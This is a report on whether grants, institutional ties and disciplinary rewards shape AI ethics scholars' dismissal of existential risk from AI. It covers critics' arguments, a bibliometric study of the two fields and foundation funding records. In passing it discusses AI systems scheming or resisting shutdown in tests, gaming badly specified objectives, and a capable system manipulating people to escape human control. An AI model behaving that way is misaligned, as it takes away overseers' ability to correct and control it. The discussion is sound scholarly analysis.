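# Funding, attention and disciplinary incentives of academic AI ethics scholars who dismiss existential risk from AI

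## Who the critics are and how a stake can bend expert judgement

AI ethics studies the social harms of artificial intelligence, such as biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and companies that are not accountable for what their systems do. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety try to keep AI systems from behaving in unintended or catastrophic ways, up to the loss of human control. Many of them take seriously an existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The critics in this report are scholars in AI ethics and in critical studies of technology who dismiss this risk, whether they hold that it is negligible, that the whole idea is misconceived or that it deserves no attention now. Many other people in AI ethics do not dismiss it.

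The critics are experts, and the public sees them that way. They also have a stake in the dispute, meaning something to gain or lose depending on which view prevails. This includes grants, influence with policymakers, standing among colleagues, and sometimes a job.

### Two fields and a public quarrel

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory (which examines how institutions keep some groups in power over others) and science and technology studies (a social science that examines how researchers and engineers produce their work). According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), the field gained momentum when automated systems went into real use and people could point to the damage. Its scholars tend to start from a documented harm and the people who suffered it.

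AI safety started from a forecast by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine far more capable than people could permanently end human control. They argued that the work of preventing this had to come before such a machine was built. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated this worry as engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward in a way its designers never intended. Many people in the field came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good and ranks extinction high among the world's problems.

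Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers attribute failures to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers attribute them to social systems that pass on old inequities. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of co-authorship stayed inside one field. The fields are less separate than that figure suggests, since by the same method 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

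In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that the two communities despised each other. Few outsiders knew or cared until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the more than 30,000 people who signed, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor reported in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). At the end of May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed this one, as Axios recalled in *Behind the Curtain* (2024), and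 so did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The pause would have stopped those companies from training more powerful systems for half a year, while the statement contained no specific demands of them.

Häggström (2024) reports in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that a surge of complaints followed both letters. He is a mathematician and declares that his own contributions lie mostly on the safety side. Many of the complaints used the distraction argument, the claim that attention or money given to existential risk is taken away from harms AI is causing now.

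Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, dates a new round of the dispute over existential risk to 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, an earlier employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. On 1 October Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and probably the best-known of the critics, gave the opposite view in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Gebru considers such claims overblown and attributes them to "regulatory capture", in which companies write the rules that bind them.

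People outside AI ethics also dismiss the risk, including the journalist Franzen, the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Andreessen and LeCun, whom Häggström classes as accelerationists, worry that excessive caution will slow AI down, while critics such as Gebru want companies under tighter control. The two camps can sound alike in a debate, but their interests differ, so knowing what one stands to gain or lose doesn't tell us what the other does.

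### Where the critics work

The field has two main conferences, both started in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats their combined proceedings, 1,775 papers by mid-2025, as roughly representative of AI ethics. According to the UT Austin School of Information (2026), FAccT draws scholars from computer science, law, the social sciences and the humanities. The field has no shortage of researchers, and FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 submissions this year, up from 812.

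Three independent institutes carry its arguments into policy:

- The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, does policy research on commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. It has been independent since mid-2022 and refuses corporate money.
- Data & Society is a nonprofit that studies the social, political and economic effects of data-centric technology. It began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, whose last grant came in 2017.
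- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is Gebru's own. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) presented it as a place for community-rooted research free of Big Tech's influence. Foundations supplied the starting budget, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021).

What a scholar can lose depends on the type of employer. A tenured professor risks grants, doctoral students and reputation, but keeps the salary whichever field comes out ahead. At an independent institute, even the salary depends on donors, and the institute has to stay visible enough to keep them. A scholar at a company studies what the employer sells. Google fired Gebru in December 2020 after managers asked for the retraction of a paper on the dangers of large language models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researcher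 Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021).

Some careers also span more than one of these types. danah boyd founded Data & Society while holding a post at Microsoft Research. In 2019 boyd was a general chair of FAccT alongside a Georgia Tech academic, and the programme chairs came from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research Montreal, according to FAccT's list of its 2019 committees. A scholar's listed affiliation may therefore show only part of what they have at stake.

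### How a stake reaches the testimony

The critics themselves argue that money shapes research. Gebru said in 2021 that DAIR would have "a different set of incentive structures", and in a June 2026 interview she said that the incentives of science should be decoupled from corporations and the military (Satyanarayana, 2026, *Timnit Gebru*). Asking how foundation money affects AI ethics holds the critics to a standard they already apply to others. But money can shape research through several processes, which produce different evidence.

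In a selection effect, a funder, employer or journalist picks people who already hold a view, so the view becomes prominent without anyone changing their mind. Institutes can also select their donors. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) requires donors to support and reflect the institute's values, so we would expect the two to agree even if no gift ever altered an opinion. The AI Now Institute promises that its funders do not dictate its areas of research or influence its findings. Even when funders fully keep to such a promise, they may have chosen an institute for what it was already going to argue.

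If a scholar was already dismissing existential risk in print before the first grant, the grant did not create that view. A funder's list of rejected applicants would be even more useful for detecting selection, since it would show whether people with other views had applied and been rejected. Even if every scholar on a panel is honest and careful, the number who agree mostly reflects the preferences of whoever chose the panel.

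The stronger charge is an influence effect, in which the stake changes what a person believes, studies or is willing to say. Häggström suggests how beliefs could change without money being involved. Speakers in AI ethics often open a talk by ruling science-fiction scenarios out of scope, sometimes with a reference to the *Terminator* films. They may do this at first to look level-headed, but Häggström suspects that after enough repetition they come to believe that AI safety is silly. He rightly calls this speculation, because he has no record of anyone's beliefs before and after. The same mechanism ought to work on a safety researcher who opens every talk with extinction. To show it in either group, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly as their stakes changed and compare them with colleagues whose stakes stayed the same.

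A stake can determine what a scholar studies without changing the scholar's opinions. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields, and interviewed 17, about studies that collect data directly from people. Nearly all thought such studies were valuable. The main obstacles were a lack of time, funding and access to participants, and many researchers also described friction with mentors and institutions. The survey was about methods rather than extinction, and it recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so its numbers don't apply to the critics, though the same process might. A scholar trained to interview people harmed by an algorithm has nobody to interview about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. That scholar will publish nothing on existential risk, but readers would be wrong to treat the silence as an opinion about the risk. Better evidence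 of the scholar's opinion would be what they study when given funding with no conditions attached.

People may also say things in public that they don't believe in private. Thorburn and his co-authors quoted a complaint that anyone who voiced fear of uncontrollable AI could expect mockery and worse job prospects. They also withheld some of their references and the names of people who had commented on their draft, because the topic was sensitive. Those commenters included people from both camps and from neither, so caution in 2023 was not confined to one side. Different answers from the same population in an anonymous survey and in signed statements would reveal a gap between public and private views. A change of position soon after tenure or a resignation would be weaker evidence, since people sometimes change their minds.

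Researchers have gathered little of this evidence for AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow that private funding, lobbying and similar pressures may be the primary drivers of the harshest confrontations between AI safety and AI ethics, but they did not study the question. They also say that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community but have largely not done the same for AI ethics.

### Defending the territory or joining the neighbour

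Imagine a scholar who has spent ten years on bias in hiring software and now watches invitations and grants go to people who work on catastrophic risk. One way to protect those ten years is dismissal: argue that the rival subject is hype and that the money belongs with real victims. Another is accommodation, which means granting the risk some weight, adopting part of the safety vocabulary or agenda, or working with safety researchers. The audit of hiring software becomes a "safety evaluation" and a new set of funders will read the proposal. The same stake sits behind both moves. (Whether the neighbour really is richer is itself in dispute. Thorburn and his co-authors found that people in ethics complained of an imbalance and that some on the safety side denied it.)

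Which move is easier probably depends on how well a scholar's skills transfer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on explaining what models do, the validity of benchmarks and governance. A scholar with a record in those areas can cross over easily, but one known for arguing that the idea of superintelligence is an ideology would first have to take back much of what they had said.

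Someone who explains the critics by their incentives can say that a scholar who dismisses existential risk from AI is protecting their field, and that one who starts to take it seriously is pursuing funding. Because this explanation can be fitted to either outcome after the fact, it doesn't predict which will happen. It gains some credibility if the person proposing it says beforehand which stake should push which scholars in which direction, and the scholars then move that way.

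### What a listener can do with a stake

The other side also has stakes. Justen opens *A guide to the AI tribes* by disclosing that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Justen's employer, takes money from Coefficient Giving, the main donor for work on catastrophic AI risk. Companies also stand to gain from talk of extinction. Thorburn and his co-authors argue that such talk helps companies recruit, attracts investment by making the product sound immensely powerful, and tilts regulation their way. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) makes the general point in its title.

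None of this makes anybody wrong. A dentist who recommends a filling earns money from it, which is a good reason to ask for the X-ray, but the tooth may still have a cavity. A speaker's stake hardly matters when listeners can follow the argument themselves. It starts to matter when they have to take an expert's word, as officials, donors and newspaper readers usually do when they hear that human extinction from AI is a fantasy.

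Such a listener has to decide how far the expert's word should move them. They first need to know exactly what the speaker denied, since "impossible" and "not worth our time this year" call for different evidence, and how often critics publish such denials. They can then examine the stakes, including who pays for the research, what the discipline rewards, what effect ties to technology companies have, and whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. A scholar who wrongly believes that it does may still act on that belief. Finally, the listener needs to check actual cases to see whether positions changed when stakes did, because any discount chosen before that would be a guess.

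## What the critics claim, and how often they publish it

In November, Duran (2026) asked Gebru in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* how AI had come to shape so much of politics. Gebru said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. She connected the latest warnings to the stock-market listings and defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want. She also said the warnings carry a "coded message" that the men building AI are the vanguard of humanity and the rest of us had better leave them in control.

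Critics who dismiss existential risk from AI may mean that the catastrophe is improbable, that it deserves lower priority than other problems, that companies promote the idea for their own ends, or that the framing is ideological. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still think that companies exploit the fear of it. Only the first claim is about how likely the catastrophe is, and the critics often spend less time on it than on the rest.

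### The catastrophe is improbable

Gebru puts the burden of proof on the other side. When journalists ask how she knows that there are no machine gods, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such a machine exists today. But safety researchers mostly worry about machines that nobody has built yet, so the fact that none exists today proves little about the risk.

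*No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a Thinking in Public blog post, makes a fuller case, drawn from computer scientist Virginia Dignum's answers to journalists from at least five countries. Dignum argues that a probability estimate needs a model of the process, a reference class of similar events and data to calibrate against, and that extinction by AI has none of these. She therefore regards a reported chance of 10, 20 or 99 percent as a personal belief, usually held by someone with "a professional or commercial stake in the answer". She adds that current systems have no mechanism for will or intentions, and that reports of models scheming or resisting shutdown come from constructed tests that prompt the behaviour. She also argues that every route to disaster requires a human decision. For example, AI can contribute to a nuclear exchange only if a state has connected it to the launch chain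 and removed the human from that chain. Dignum accepts that AI lowers the knowledge barrier for biological weapons and calls that risk real, but she classes it as a danger of people using a tool.

If nobody can justify a probability of 20%, nobody can justify a flat "no" either, so the critics' case has to rest on the missing mechanism. Here Dignum is closer to the safety researchers than the title suggests. Dignum writes that an agent with a goal and no limits on how to reach it "will blindly follow the goal", and compares it to King Midas. Safety researchers who worry about badly specified objectives fear much the same thing, and their worry doesn't require a machine with a will. They disagree with Dignum about whether the problem has a solution. Dignum says that researchers on autonomous agents have understood and addressed it for thirty years. Whether their methods work for today's far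 more capable agents is an engineering question, and outsiders can follow the answer. The statement about constructed tests is even easier to check, because one well-documented case outside such a test would refute it, and the incidents of 2026 are the obvious place to look for one.

The most detailed argument that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction comes from outside AI ethics. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made it in 2023 in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They were three Montreal academics and a Google vice president. They start from the ways one species has driven another extinct: by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that AI doesn't compete with anyone for resources, because people supply its power, chips and networks. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip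 factories all ran by themselves, and robotics lags far behind software. People could intervene at each step towards such an economy. They call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", though not impossible.

A checkpoint protects people only if somebody watches it and is willing to stop, and the firms and governments that would have to stop gain from each step. A capable system might also persuade people to do the physical work for it. Richards and his co-authors consider this and recommend teaching people to resist manipulation, much as employers train staff to spot phishing. That seems a weak defense against a superintelligence, which they had assumed for the sake of argument. But they specify what would have to change before they would worry more, and readers can check those conditions in any later year, regardless of who employs the authors. A stake in the debate may make scholars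 sound more certain about the odds than their reasons justify, but readers can still assess those reasons.

### Present harms come first

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024 for giving priority to the risks AI poses today. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they said that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, exploited labour and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and from AI's benefits in medicine. Jecker blamed this partly on who does the talking, saying that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a loan or parole.

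Dignum cites cases from the Netherlands and Australia. In the Netherlands, an automated risk system wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, many with a migration background, of benefit fraud. Some lost their homes or had children placed in care, and the government fell. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices, and a Royal Commission found that it had caused serious harm, including deaths. Official inquiries documented the harms in both countries, so the evidence for them does not depend on the critics.

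Ranking them above extinction requires a further argument. Richards and his co-authors argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero outweighs everything else. They say people don't set priorities that way, and note that we spend little on deflecting asteroids although one could wipe us out.

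That argument works if the chance of extinction is tiny. In September, Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10% within a decade, which would make extinction a priority by ordinary arithmetic, without any infinities. The ranking therefore depends on the first claim, and a scholar who declines to discuss probability has left out a premise. The ranking also depends on the distraction argument, because one problem can crowd out the other only if they compete for the same attention.

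Several scholars who sound like critics hold milder views. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, write for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously and object only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what a human mind can) receive while existing models already need governing. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *AI’s existential crisis* that the public, which helps to pay for AI, should demand more than a promise of growth from companies that call their own products an existential danger. Wachter had argued in July, according to the Institute's *How much is AI hacking your emotions?* (2026), that the public is "in all but name a shareholder"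 of these companies. One can demand a better return for the public and still believe the warnings, so neither group's argument amounts to denying the risk.

A scholar's own stake could distort this claim more than the other three. The ranking depends on values as well as facts, so no record can show that a scholar got it wrong, and scholars usually rank their own subject first. Jecker also said that technology workers lack training in ethics and "shouldn't lead ethics debates in the public square". She may be right, but ethicists would lead those debates instead. Safety researchers who rank extinction first also have a stake in their ranking. A ranking deserves more trust when it favours somebody else's field, as Gebru's did when she raised climate change with Musk.

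### Companies profit from the fear

On 1 October Gebru told Democracy Now! that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". The timing helped her argument. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that two days earlier, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other firms had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards.

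Gebru had given WIRED the reasoning in September. In a passage that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, investigators ask who built it so badly, and she wants them to treat a model that "went rogue" the same way. This is hard to fault as a point about responsibility, but it doesn't help people who have to cross the bridge find out whether it will fall.

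Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, presents the accusation as a history in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, he writes, whereas AI companies draw attention to a larger harm in the future. Musk and some other executives backed the pause letter of March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them observed the pause. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. By his account, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act within months.

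Readers can check nearly all of this without trusting the speaker. Speeches, draft laws and lobbying disclosures are public, so anyone can compare what a company says about extinction with the rules it asks for. Kayser-Bril says official documents from before the boom, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the Obama White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentioned the possibility that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct. It concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy, which is fairly close to his larger point.

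Gebru recalls Musk telling her in 2015 that AI could kill every human. If she is right, the fear is older than the AI Act, and a wish to weaken that law can explain only why people later voiced it more. She also told Duran that companies had amplified the danger ahead of their stock-market listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. If the same incentive can explain both listing and not listing, it can't predict which a company will do. Explaining the critics' views by their grants has the same problem.

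Proof that companies exploit fear of extinction from AI would be a good reason to discount what their executives say about it, but not to discount people who hold the same view and gain nothing from it. A critic's own stake is most likely to show in whom they accuse. A scholar who examines the motives of companies but not those of universities and foundations can get every fact right and still give a lopsided picture.

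### The framing is ideological

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave this claim its best-known form in a 2024 article on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and several advocate using technology to transcend human limits. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a way to save space, because Nick Bostrom alone was linked to so many of the movements that tracing each person's ties through a whole paper became unmanageable. Gebru says she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement", from why people want to build AGI to what they imagine it will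 do.

On this account, the people who promise utopia and the people who predict extinction share an ancestry, and both assume that a godlike machine is coming and that the right people must build it. The warnings then raise the builders' status as much as the promises do. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), an artist and researcher's critical overview of AI speculation, makes the more general claim that AI scientists' bold predictions stem partly from vague theoretical assumptions and partly from the worldviews of people with an interest in the field.

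Researchers can check the historical half of this critique against the record, including who founded which institute, who paid for it and who shared an office with whom. That history does not show that the forecast is wrong, because people with ugly or eccentric motives can still be right about a danger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that it is an oversimplification to treat everyone in AI safety as a committed longtermist. An engineer can fear losing control of a system within ten years without holding any theory about the far future. The critique can explain why a small group found the idea plausible before there was much evidence, which is a reason to ask for the evidence. Critics may also have a professional stake in this argument, since scholars in some disciplines earn a reputation by uncovering the ideology behind technical claims.

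### How often the two fields confront each other in print

Interviews and essays show what the best-known critics think. To see what the field publishes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers up to 9 July 2025 for a study they released in March 2026 and later revised. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

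They rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. Counting 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high on each scale gives four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Number of papers |
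|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of all papers. Three quarters of ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never mention AI ethics. In compartmentalized coexistence, authors place the other field's concerns next to their own without discussing its positions. In critical bridging, they work through the disagreement and look for common problems. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers, but the counts are small, at 26 and 6. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of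 safety papers are confrontational.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna rated each paper after reading its title, abstract and full text. The researchers left out 19 papers whose text was not online. They then rated 272 papers themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 drawn at random from the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means agreement no more often than by chance, 1 means constant agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they differed from the model, they read its explanation and changed their own rating if they found it convincing. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which is conventionally called substantial. Because the researchers had by then seen the model's reasons, the first pair of scores better indicates how far two independent readers would agree.

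The check could also have missed some cases. Even if all 100 disengaged papers in the sample were classified correctly, about 3% of the whole group could still be misclassified because of ordinary sampling error. That is roughly 100 papers, three times the number of confrontations found. The contrast between the fields is probably real, but the second decimal of 1.48% is not reliable.

The 1.48% figure counts confrontational papers, so it also shouldn't be read as the share of ethics papers that dismiss existential risk. Many of the confrontational papers dispute whether designers can reduce conflicting human values to a single target for a machine. Only 14 of the 32 touch on the theme that covers catastrophe and how to frame it, according to a second language model, whose coding was not checked against independent readers. The figure also leaves out some dismissals, since a paper that dismisses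 extinction risk in one sentence of its introduction would score 2 for engagement and count as disengaged. About a fifth of all ethics papers mention AI safety and still count as disengaged, and the published figures don't show how many of those mentions are dismissive.

Silence doesn't amount to dismissal either. If it did, most safety researchers would be dismissing algorithmic bias.

Proceedings also omit what scholars say elsewhere. Dignum wrote on a blog, Kayser-Bril in a newsletter and Jecker in a medical journal, while Gebru spoke to reporters. Her article with Torres appeared in the journal *First Monday*, so even the best-known attack on the idea of existential risk falls outside the corpus of ethics papers. Open hostility may well be more common in the media than at conferences, because journalists look for a clear opponent and reviewers tend to strike out insults. If so, the scholars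 whom reporters call most often are a poor sample of the field. Gebru gave at least three interviews on the subject between September and November 2026. News readers could easily mistake her position for the whole field's, when most AI ethics papers contain no position on the matter.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have interests of their own. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon, and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences paid for part of her work. They coded what the papers argue but not who paid for them, so they leave open how much particular funding sources encourage confrontation rather than bridging.

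## Who pays for AI ethics research

To judge whether a grant pushed a scholar towards confrontation, a reader first has to find the grant. Authors name whoever paid for a paper in its acknowledgements, often with an award number that readers can use to find the funder's description of the project. They seldom mention the donors who sustain their research centre, a fellowship that ended last year or consulting fees. Professors also tend to leave out their university, which pays their salary and is often their largest funder.

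There are more public records of how institutes are funded. American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, and many also publish annual reports and audited accounts. A charity can keep its donors' names out of the public copy of its return, but a private foundation has to list every grant it pays, so it is often quicker to search the donor's records. Some foundations also list their grants in an online database.

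### Tracing one institute

Data & Society, the institute danah boyd founded, posts its tax returns and audited accounts online. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 23 supporters without amounts, including the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations, the Omidyar Network, the National Science Foundation and a university ethics lab with IBM in its name. Another is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for other donors, so the list doesn't identify the original donors.

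Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026) lists amounts but not funders' names. Revenue was $6.6 million in the year to May 2025. Government grants made up $70,707 of that, about 1%, and nearly all the rest was donations. Three donors supplied about 64% of revenue, up from 46% the year before. Donors had tied $5.5 million of the $6.5 million in contributions to a particular purpose or date. Pay and benefits made up 82% of spending, and the money free for general use over the following year would have covered about seven months of costs.

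An institute in that position would soon have to cut jobs if a large donor left. When Gebru founded DAIR, she wrote in an op-ed quoted by Tech Brew (2021) that if she antagonised a potential funder, "it is not only my job on the line" but also her colleagues' jobs. She was referring to technology billionaires who control philanthropy, but the pressure is the same when the donor is a foundation whose politics she shares.

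The 64% figure may partly reflect when grants were recorded. Accountants book an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, even if the money arrives over three years, so one large award can make an institute look more dependent in one year and less dependent in the next.

To find out who received how much, a reader has to consult the donors' records. The MacArthur Foundation's grants database page, *Data & Society Research Institute*, lists fourteen grants between 2014 and 2024, totaling $4.76 million. One of the first two paid for research on "intelligent systems", software that takes over decisions from human managers. About $3.3 million of this came before 2023, when the open letters on AI risk appeared, so MacArthur didn't start funding the institute because of anything it said about the letters.

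MacArthur's general support, which an institute can spend as it likes, rose from $300,000 a year under the 2020 grant to about $467,000 a year under the 2024 grant. The letters may be one reason, but ChatGPT had also made AI a much larger public issue between the two grants. None of the fourteen descriptions mentions extinction.

The descriptions also show a change in the institute's purpose. In 2016 MacArthur wrote that Data & Society informed debates "instead of taking a particular position." By 2018 the institute's first objective was to "challenge existing narratives" about technology, and in the latest annual report its goal is to shift power away from the technology industry. MacArthur funded the institute under each of these aims. The database doesn't show whether the foundation wanted a more combative institute or the institute changed first and the foundation liked the result. The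 change came at least five years before the public quarrel over extinction.

### What the foundations pay for

The same few donors also fund other organisations. The table shows what the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave between 2019 and 2023 to DAIR and to the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose bias in AI systems.

| Recipient | Ford Foundation | MacArthur Foundation |
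|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $210,000 (2019); $200,000 (2020); $570,000 over five years (2021); $1.33 million over three years (August 2023) | $500,000 over two years (2023) |
| DAIR | $1 million over three years (2021); $1.1 million over two years (August 2023) | $1 million over two years (2021) |

DAIR started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew, so Ford and MacArthur supplied more than half. DAIR also named the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as founding donors. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 more.

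Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000 in August 2023, a few months after Gebru had become one of the best-known opponents of the extinction warnings. We would expect that timing if Ford were rewarding dismissal of the risk, but also if a successful new institute were renewing its first large grant in the year chatbots became widely popular. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing DAIR with similar institutes that stayed out of the dispute or took the warnings seriously. But if Gebru remembers her 2015 exchange with Musk correctly, she was playing down the risk six years before the first grant, so the foundations didn't create that view.

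In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists five aims: protecting democracy and rights, innovating for the public good, empowering workers, making companies accountable, and developing international rules. It is unclear how much of the money was new, since Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes the $200 million as already invested.

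In October 2025, ten foundations, six of them from the 2023 group, formed a larger coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Members must make grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, the arts, work and security), according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). The $500 million isn't a single fund that scholars can apply to, because members also continue to make their own grants. The Siegel Family Endowment, for example, committed $1 million to the coalition and said it would keep making separate grants on similar themes.

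The coalition's shared fund made its first awards in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in grants to named organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call. AI Now received $500,000 for research on accountability for AI's effects on "labor, climate, and government". DAIR received the same amount to connect researchers who work with communities. Data & Society will lead a $3 million programme called AI Civics, which starts with public meetings in libraries. The grant equals nearly half of Data & Society's annual revenue, but the institute has a partner in the programme and may spend the money over several years.

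The MacArthur Foundation also announced $10 million of its own grants to support the coalition. It gave AI Now $2 million, four times the institute's award from the shared fund, to expand its work on national security. Data & Society received $500,000 for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI.

### Whether the foundations reward dismissal

None of these announcements requires anyone to deny that AI could cause human extinction. When Humanity AI started, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said that "the stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". A scholar could agree with this whether they thought the companies were building a dangerous superintelligence or a faulty chatbot. The coalition's examples are closer to the faulty chatbot. Under security, the MacArthur Foundation mentions driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which suggests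 that the money is for harms to particular people now.

Omidyar's 2023 statement also suggests that it wasn't rewarding scholars for dismissing existential risk. Michele Lawrence Jawando, then a senior vice president there, wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Jawando didn't define "extreme", and the phrase may have been a courtesy to Vice President Kamala Harris, whose speech the announcement accompanied. Still, a funder that considered extreme harms a fantasy would be unlikely to promise to help prevent them.

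The list of grantees is stronger evidence than the quotations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that each received $500,000, including Gebru's institute, the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Partnership on AI, where companies and civil society groups work together. The last two are not known for attacking the idea of existential risk. MacArthur also gave the Brookings Institution, a mainstream think tank, as much as it gave AI Now. If the foundations paid extra for dismissing existential risk, we would expect the critics to have received more than these organisations did.

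MacArthur wants the public to understand that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable", and Data & Society aims to tell stories that "counter technocentric hype". Many critics regard extinction warnings as part of both, so they could reasonably think that attacking the warnings would please the donor. But people who campaign for a pause in AI development also deny that AI development is inevitable. Data & Society's summary of its 2025 work covers chatbots and mental health, data centres, jobs and scams. Its briefs on the "myths of AI" deal with claims about efficiency, state regulation and data centres, and none is about extinction.

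The European AI & Society Fund pays for framing more openly. Its *Call for proposals* offers €2 million, in grants of up to €150,000, to organisations that will develop "narratives" to compete with those of Big Tech. Applicants must work on data centres, jobs or young people's lives, subjects the fund chose because the public already feels strongly about them. Even this programme therefore does not directly reward dismissing existential risk, and an essay calling superintelligence a myth would fit no better than one about how to survive it.

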